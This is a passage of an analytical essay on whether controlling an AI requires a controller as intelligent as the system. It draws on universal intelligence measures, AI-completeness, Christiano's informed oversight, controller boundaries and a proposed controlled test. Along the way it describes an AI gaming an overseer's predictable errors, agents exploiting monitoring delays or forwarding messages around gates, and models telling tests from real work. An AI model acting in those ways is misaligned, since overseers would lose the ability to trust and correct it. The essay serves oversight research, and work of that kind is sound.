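The sum covers every computable environment μ that meets this limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the description length of μ in bits, so the weights follow the same rule as Ruffini's universal prior. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

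Legg and Hutter note that renaming the parts of this framework gives the standard setup of control theory. A controller can be scored in an environment that contains the controlled system S and gives a reward of 1 if the outcome stays inside G for the agreed period. V is then the controller's chance of success.

A single task of this kind has almost no effect on Υ. Even if a program of only 1,000 bits could describe the whole environment, including S, the environment's weight would be 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. Similarly, Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, though it plays chess superbly.

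This low weight is reasonable, because one success may be luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. By then a clever player has noticed that saying yes earns money, so they say yes again and are shot. A less clever player who hasn't noticed may say no and survive. Similarly, a guard who rejects every request without reading it will stop an attack that fools a more careful colleague.

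With this measure, the parity claim is falsifiable in principle, and it fails for at least one opposing system. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that tracks which actions led to rewards and usually repeats the best one, because the program does a little better than chance in a huge range of environments. Suppose the program plays chess against Deep Blue, gets a reward for winning, and would win by default if Deep Blue didn't play. Let G be the outcomes in which the program doesn't win. Deep Blue will keep almost every game in G despite its lower universal intelligence. The ranking rests on an informal argument, since nobody can compute Υ, and a defender could restrict the claim to opposing systems that score much higher than the learning program.

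The measure does make the parity claim circular if control of S carries enough weight. Description lengths depend on the programming language. For reasonable languages the difference is small, but someone could invent one in which a one-bit program describes the control task, giving it a weight of 1/2. All the weights add up to at most 1, so the weights of the other tasks total at most 1/2. Suppose a copy of S would let S do as it liked, and so would score 0 on the control task. Then S scores at most 1/2 in total. Any controller that always succeeds gets 1/2 from this task alone, so it ranks at least as high as S even if it is useless at everything else.

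Choosing fewer environments can have the same effect. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula still gives a measure of intelligence with a smaller set. Tasks that involve controlling S would have all the weight if the set contained nothing else. If they had only 1% of the weight, success at them would add at most 0.01 to the controller's score, which S could easily make up on other tasks.

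### AI-complete and alignment-complete

A defender of parity could also argue that control is so hard that anything able to control an AI could do every other intellectual task. Researchers call a problem AI-complete if solving it would also solve every other problem in AI. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, the problems in NP to which every other problem in NP reduces in polynomial time.

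One NP-complete problem is deciding whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. Suppose someone wants to colour a map of 50 regions in three colours so that no neighbours match. She can write a formula with 150 yes-or-no variables, one for each combination of region and colour. The formula needs 50 conditions to give every region a colour and, if the map has 100 borders, 300 more to give neighbours different colours. A program that solves such formulas can then colour her map, and the conversion takes little work.

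AI-completeness rarely comes with a conversion like this. Yampolskiy proposed a formal version, in which AI problems are those that people can solve and the conversion must take polynomial time. He suggests that the Turing test, where a machine must pass for a person in conversation, is AI-complete. The conversion is fairly clear in that case, because anyone can pose a problem to the machine as a question. For most other tasks, researchers who use the label are stating a belief. They once applied it to machine translation, which language models now do well. These models can do many other things too, so their success at translation doesn't settle whether the label was right.

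Samin uses the term "alignment-complete" differently. He counts a system as superhuman if it can produce, in a short time, as much hard intellectual work as it would take to align superhuman systems, and he calls the problem of aligning such a system alignment-complete. Solving one such problem would essentially solve alignment and probably avoid catastrophe, but it takes a great deal of hard human work, and safely automating that work is itself alignment-complete.

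The implied conversion is to align one such system and then set it to work on the remaining problems. This connects alignment problems with one another, but it doesn't show that a controller has general intelligence, because the aligned system does the remaining work. Samin separately believes that safely designing and overseeing a superhuman system takes another superhuman system. This is partly true by definition, since he would call anything superhuman if it did all the alignment work quickly. But he also thinks that people could in principle solve the problem, perhaps after generations of work by thousands or millions of scientists, so his definition doesn't rule out slower controllers.

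To show that control is AI-complete, someone would have to turn a working controller into a general AI at small extra cost:

1. A cheap program, the translator, takes any question from a broad test and turns it into one or more situations for the controller.
2. The controller decides in each situation, for example by blocking or allowing a plan.
3. The translator works out the answer to the question from these decisions.

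This works if the controller blocks every harmful plan and allows every harmless one. To find out whether a mathematical proof is valid, the translator submits a plan to cut off a hospital's power if the proof is valid and do nothing otherwise. The controller blocks the plan only if the proof is valid. Longer answers take more plans, such as one to cut the power if the best next token is in the first half of the vocabulary. Seventeen decisions are enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, so a 1,000-token answer takes 17,000 decisions.

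Alfonseca and colleagues used the same trick to turn a perfect detector of harm into a solution to the halting problem. The trick doesn't work on a cautious controller, which would block every plan that might cut the power, so its decisions would give no information about the answer. Nobody seems to have given a reduction for controllers that may reject harmless plans or make occasional mistakes. No reduction is possible for some controllers, such as a timer, which does the same thing whatever the question is, so the translator would have to find the answer by itself.

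### Knowing what the system knows

In Paul Christiano's work on oversight, the overseer needs knowledge instead of general ability. In the problem he calls informed oversight, an overseer has to find out everything the system knows about how good its proposed action is. Suppose an AI has to paint an original picture and copies an obscure painting instead. An overseer who is more intelligent than the AI may still approve the copy because she has never seen the painting. jessicat (2016) explains in *Informed oversight* that an overseer may struggle even when it is smarter than the agent it oversees.

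When an overseer rewards a system according to her estimate of each output's value, control can fail if the system can predict her errors. If it can't predict where her estimates are wrong, its best way to get a high reward is to produce something of high value. If it can predict that she overrates copies of forgotten paintings, it will produce those. Being more intelligent than the system is therefore not sufficient for this kind of control.

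In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer that is better informed than the system. He begins by attributing beliefs to the system in every reasonable way. For example, if a program reports that 113,327 is prime and would have reported otherwise had it not been, we can say that it knows this. He then compares the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a third party, J. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every quantity X with a limited range and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs:

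*J's estimate of X, given Φ = J's estimate of the overseer's estimate of X, given Φ*

In other words, J still trusts the overseer after learning what the system believes. Suppose a system designs a computer, and the overseer thinks there is a 2% chance that an attacker could take it over through a backdoor. J then learns that the system thinks the chance is 90%. If J still says 2%, the overseer's belief dominates the system's on this question. If J moves towards 90%, J thinks the system knows something the overseer has missed. An overseer is universal if its beliefs dominate those of every system it might face, under every reasonable way of attributing beliefs.

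No fixed overseer could do this for arbitrarily large systems, so Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the system's. He hopes the overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than the system, for example with a fixed multiple of its resources. The overseer might be a debate judged by a person, or a person whose assistants have their own assistants, and it could also inspect the system's internals and training data. These are proposals for making oversight work, so they don't show that an overseer with fewer resources would fail.

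A timer can switch off an idle machine without any of the machine's knowledge, so the claim that every controller must be universal is false. Christiano's universality condition is more plausible for overseers that train a system by rewarding it. The condition isn't circular, because an overseer can know everything the system knows and still be unable to stop it, and the timer shows that control is possible without that knowledge.

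Christiano's definition could become circular through the word "reasonable", which he calls its biggest source of informality. His guideline is that the method of attributing beliefs mustn't do the hard work itself, but this still allows many interpretations. We can treat a chess program as trying to win and say it has beliefs about the rules, or treat it as imitating a person and say it has beliefs about people. A commenter objected that nobody can generally deduce an imperfectly rational system's beliefs from its outputs, so the interpreter has to supply part of the answer. A defender of the claim could then use the success or failure of control to decide who knew what. If an overseer fails, the defender could look for an interpretation in which the system knew something extra. If an ignorant overseer succeeds, the defender could dismiss every interpretation in which the system knew more.

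The choice of J causes a similar difficulty. If Alice judges a debate, it may be universal from her viewpoint but not from that of someone who knows things she doesn't. Some versions of the proposal shield the human judge from long or complicated inputs, in which case J must have equally limited knowledge. Christiano admits that deciding whether such a viewpoint is good enough risks begging the question, though he thinks it is probably all right.

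Universality is hard to check but not circular if experimenters settle the rules for attributing beliefs and the choice of J beforehand. They could plant facts in a system's training data, such as 200 security flaws in software libraries. They would let the overseer inspect whatever the proposal allows, and ask the overseer about each design the system produces. If the system exploited a flaw that the overseer missed, the overseer wouldn't be universal from the viewpoint of the experimenters, who know all 200. An overseer that caught every planted flaw might still miss something that nobody had thought to plant.

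### Three repairs

**Measuring intelligence without the control task** repairs the definition of intelligence as getting one's way. The controller and the system are each scored on how often they beat the same outside opponents, and contests between the two are excluded. Suppose the guard wins 20 of 50 negotiations and strategy games, and the machine wins 40. If she then turns the machine off on 999 nights in a thousand while it does its best to stop her, she has controlled it with half its score, and the parity claim is false for k = 1. If the scores did predict who controls whom, that would be a discovery about intelligence rather than a consequence of the definition.

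**Experimenters should fix the measure before the trial.** *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the Legg–Hutter measure is only a theoretical definition and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Anyone who approximates it has to choose a programming language, a sample of environments and a time limit, and could choose them after the trial to suit the result. Experimenters should publish these choices in advance, as they should the list of abilities in a task-specific benchmark. They might draw 1,000 environments at random according to their weights and average each party's rewards. The standard error of each average would be at most about 0.016, so a difference of 0.1 would be very unlikely to be chance. They can also publish in advance the score above which a system counts as a superintelligence, so that a weaker controller's success can't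 disqualify the system.

**The reduction needs a compute limit.** Without one, the claim that control is AI-complete is trivial, because anyone can turn a timer into a general AI by attaching a language model to it. Suppose the controller is a filter that uses 16,000 operations per decision, and the translator may use no more compute than the filter. With 17,000 decisions, the two would produce a 1,000-token answer in about 540 million operations. A language model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 trillion, roughly 37,000 times as many. Nobody knows how to build a general AI that runs on so little compute, so if the filter kept an opposing system within bounds, that would be strong evidence that controlling that system isn't AI-complete. A controller as large as a language model would be less informative, since a translator that failed to get general answers out of it might just be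 a bad translator.

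## What counts as the controller

Scoring a controller requires first deciding what belongs to it. Suppose a company has trained a coding agent and lets it work on the company's software at night. An engineer on duty can stop the agent with a switch. A monitor, a much smaller language model, reads everything the agent does and alerts her to anything suspicious. Other staff set the agent's permissions and investigate her reports. For a year the outcomes stay inside G, which they wouldn't have without these precautions.

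The table gives invented scores for the agent and for four possible controllers. The compute columns count only operations by computers.

| | Compute per action | Coding test | Agent's actions predicted | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 2 × 10^15 | 80% | 50% | 10^26 |
| Engineer with the switch | 0 | 55% | 10% | 0 |
| Engineer and monitor | 4 × 10^15 | 65% | 35% | 10^24 |
| Whole company | 5 × 10^15 | 90% | 60% | 10^24 |
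| Company and the agent's training | 5 × 10^15 | 90% | 60% | 1.01 × 10^26 |

If the controller is the engineer alone, her success refutes strict parity on all four measures. Counting the monitor as part of the controller brings compute per action up to parity. Counting the rest of the company brings coding and prediction up to parity, and counting the agent's training does the same for training compute. The year's events are the same wherever the boundary is drawn, so a defender of the claim who can choose the boundary afterwards can always avoid a refutation.

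In the last row, parity in training compute is trivial. The controller's total includes the agent's own 10^26 operations, so it can't be lower than the agent's. This would be true of any object defined to include the agent's training, even if the object did nothing to control the agent and the agent escaped on the first night. Parity in description length is similarly trivial, because a controller that includes the agent's training code, data and random seed already contains a description of the agent.

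Leaving training out altogether is also unsatisfactory, because training is a means of control. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) divides the control of AI into ten layers, from hardware to society, and training is one of them. A fairer rule would count only the training that shaped the agent's conduct toward the controller's total. If that took 1% of the agent's training compute, the controller's total would be 2 × 10^24, or 2% of the agent's, and the company's success would again refute parity. But this division of training is rough, because an agent can follow a rule only if it learned to understand the rule in the rest of its training.

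### Boundaries in practice

Ashby met the same difficulty with a gas-heated incubator, in which a capsule swells as the temperature rises and turns down the flame. The flame could be counted as part of the regulator or part of what it regulates, and Ashby called the distinction between the two "somewhat arbitrary" in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*.

Safety engineers must decide what counts as a controller whenever they use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that describes a system as controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied it to a typical AI developer that uses coding agents internally in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They drew the boundary around the developer's organisation and expect other analysts to identify different controllers from the same documents. They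 found four control actions, including pausing a system and reporting incidents, for which the public record names no responsible person or body. Somebody inside each company may well have these jobs, but an outsider can't score a controller without knowing who or what it is.

Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) places the behaviour of people and organisations inside the controlled system, so some of the company's staff would count towards the agent's side. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns roles instead of people to each side. A radiologist who uses an AI to read scans is part of the system under oversight, but she is also an overseer when she overrides its diagnosis. Her intelligence would then count on both sides of a parity comparison.

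In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer a possible counterexample to parity, a chief executive who controls an organisation of thousands of people whose collective intelligence far exceeds hers. This is a counterexample only if the executive alone counts as the controller. She relies on managers and auditors, and if they count too, the controller includes a good part of the organisation. Barrett and colleagues also caution that an AI may differ from an organisation in its speed and how widely it can deceive.

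### Design and operation

A lock needs no intelligence to keep a door shut, but generations of locksmiths developed its mechanism. Similarly, a type checker reads programs before they run and rejects any that try, for example, to multiply a name by a number. The checker only applies fixed rules, but logicians and programmers took decades to develop them.

The parity claim could therefore mean that the controller itself must be as intelligent as the system, or that the controller's designers must be. The lock and the type checker count against the first reading. Freivalds' random check of matrix products counts against the second, because he devised it in the 1970s and it catches errors by any system, however intelligent.

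Ashby explained how a designer with modest capacity can achieve a large amount of regulation. Suppose keeping a water bath at a constant temperature takes 100 corrections a day, each a one-bit choice between heating and cooling, or 36,500 bits a year. If the designer can build a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of choices, she gets about 36 times as much regulation in a year as she put in. The remaining information comes from the bath's temperature, which reaches the thermostat without passing through her. Ashby concluded that when one regulator builds another, the first one's capacity doesn't limit the second's. He was writing about variety, not intelligence, but his result casts doubt on the assumption that designers can control only what is at or below their own level.

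A designer's contribution is also hard to add to a controller's score, because it depends on the alternatives she chose from. In one of Ashby's exercises, a penny stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each with one of 10 intensities, so specifying it takes nearly 50,000 bits. But if the Queen picks the same stamp from three finished designs, she supplies only about 1.6 bits. Likewise, a company that buys one of three monitors contributes far less design than a company that writes an identical monitor itself. If the controller's score included its designers' work, the AI's score would have to include its designers' work too, and some people, such as the chip designers, would count toward both.

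The design version is more plausible when the system opposes its controller. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), which discusses gates that every action of an AI has to pass through, warns that a gate enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. Suppose a gate lets an agent send messages only to approved addresses. The agent could still reach other addresses by persuading someone at an approved one to forward a message. The designer has to anticipate this, whereas the agent can look for gaps in the finished rule.

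Some controllers also keep changing after their designers have finished. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) describes five levels of control system, from fixed rules to AI agents that build new control structures and set new objectives while running. At the highest level, much of the design happens during operation. To separate the two, an experimenter can fix a start time and count all later work as operation.

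### Advantages that aren't capability

A controller may also succeed because of its position. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, separate ability from authority in a formula for what they call control mass:

*control mass = decisions per hour × average impact × reach × φ*

Here φ is the fraction of decisions that a party may carry out and that no one can reverse in practice. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions an hour and a manager makes 20, all with an impact and reach of 1. If the AI may carry out one decision in a thousand and the manager may carry out all of hers, the AI has a control mass of 10 and she has 20. Shu and Wei's main theorem is that people remain in control as long as certain limits on AI authority hold. That is close to true by definition, and an opposing system would try to break the limits. The example still shows how a slower party can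 have more control because of its permissions.

Time is another advantage. Carlucci and colleagues point to a 30-minute monitoring delay in the controls developers have described. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions before an alert arrived, however capable the person receiving it. Acting first also helps, because an engineer can disconnect the network before the agent starts but may be too late an hour afterwards.

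Access to internals can matter even more. A linear probe can detect deception, but only if the controller has the model's activations.

A controller may also be able to copy and reset the system. If it runs 300 copies in separate simulations, and each has a 1% chance of trying something harmful, the chance that at least one will try is about 95%. Resetting a copy also erases whatever it learned from a failed attempt. These abilities help less if the system can tell a simulation from real work.

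The system can have advantages of its own, such as speed or knowledge of the software it works on. Barrett and colleagues list differences in processing speed separately from differences in knowledge and reasoning. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight capability" to cover authority, skill, willingness and other conditions, so low oversight capability needn't mean low intelligence.

### A controlled test

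Suppose a company tests two monitors. It gives the stronger one access to the agent's internals and permission to block actions, while the weaker one can only send emails. If only the stronger monitor succeeds, nobody can tell whether its capability or its access and permissions made the difference. A test of the parity claim has to vary capability while keeping everything else the same.

| Role in the test | Variables |
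|---|---|
| Varied | The controller's score on tests unrelated to the job, from 20% to 120% of the system's score |
| Fixed | The job, the system, the controller's boundary and instructions, access to internals, time per decision, permissions, who acts first, and the number of copies and resets |
| Measured | How often the outcome leaves G, and how much useful work the controller prevents |

The system has to try to defeat every controller, with the same amount of preparation each time. The experimenters also need trials with no controller, to confirm that the outcome leaves G more often without one. The way the controller works has to stay fixed, because in Zhang and Shrestha's experiments the same pairs of models did better or worse depending on how the researchers combined them.

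Suppose ε is one in a thousand. About 3,000 independent trials without a breach would establish, with 95% confidence, that a controller's failure rate is below ε. If a controller with 40% of the system's score met this standard without preventing too much useful work, strict parity would be false for that job, and so would any version with k above 0.4.

The result would favour parity if controllers consistently failed when they scored below the system and succeeded when they matched or exceeded its score. But the experimenters should still repeat the series, giving the controllers different advantages. If the lowest successful score fell from 80% of the system's to 30% when the controllers gained access to internals, no single k would describe both situations. If every controller failed, including those that scored above the system, the test would not show whether parity is necessary.

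Some advantages are hard to hold fixed. A fast controller can do more with ten seconds per decision than a slow one, so the experimenters have to decide whether speed is part of capability. Access to internals also helps a controller more if it can interpret them. Here the experimenters should give every controller the same access, even if some benefit more, because making better use of the same information is part of being more capable.

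### What a failure shows

A weaker controller's failure supports the parity claim only if the controller failed because it lacked capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much oversight AI research needs, how much an organisation could provide and how much it actually achieves. Suppose agents make 500 changes a day that need review. The staff could review 600, but the company has them review only 200 to save money. The other 300 go unchecked, though the staff could have reviewed them.

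The engineer in the first example could fail in several ways.

| What went wrong | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| She needed a manager's permission to use the switch, and he was asleep | Authority |
| The alert arrived half an hour late | A faster alert |
| The company had turned the monitor off to save money | Using the monitor it already had |
| She read a harmful change but didn't understand what it would do | Greater ability, or a rule against that kind of change |

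A lack of ability caused the failure only in the last case. Safeguards can also weaken while everyone's ability stays the same, and Carlucci and colleagues describe how ordinary variation in daily work could gradually cause this. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. This is evidence of faulty settings, but it doesn't show that only an equally intelligent controller could have prevented the breaches.

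If people of the same ability could have prevented the failure with a checklist, greater intelligence wasn't necessary, even if a more intelligent controller would have noticed the wrong settings. The engineer who misunderstood the harmful change needed more ability or a better rule, but not necessarily parity with the agent. A colleague who scored somewhat higher than she did, but still far below the agent, might have understood the change.
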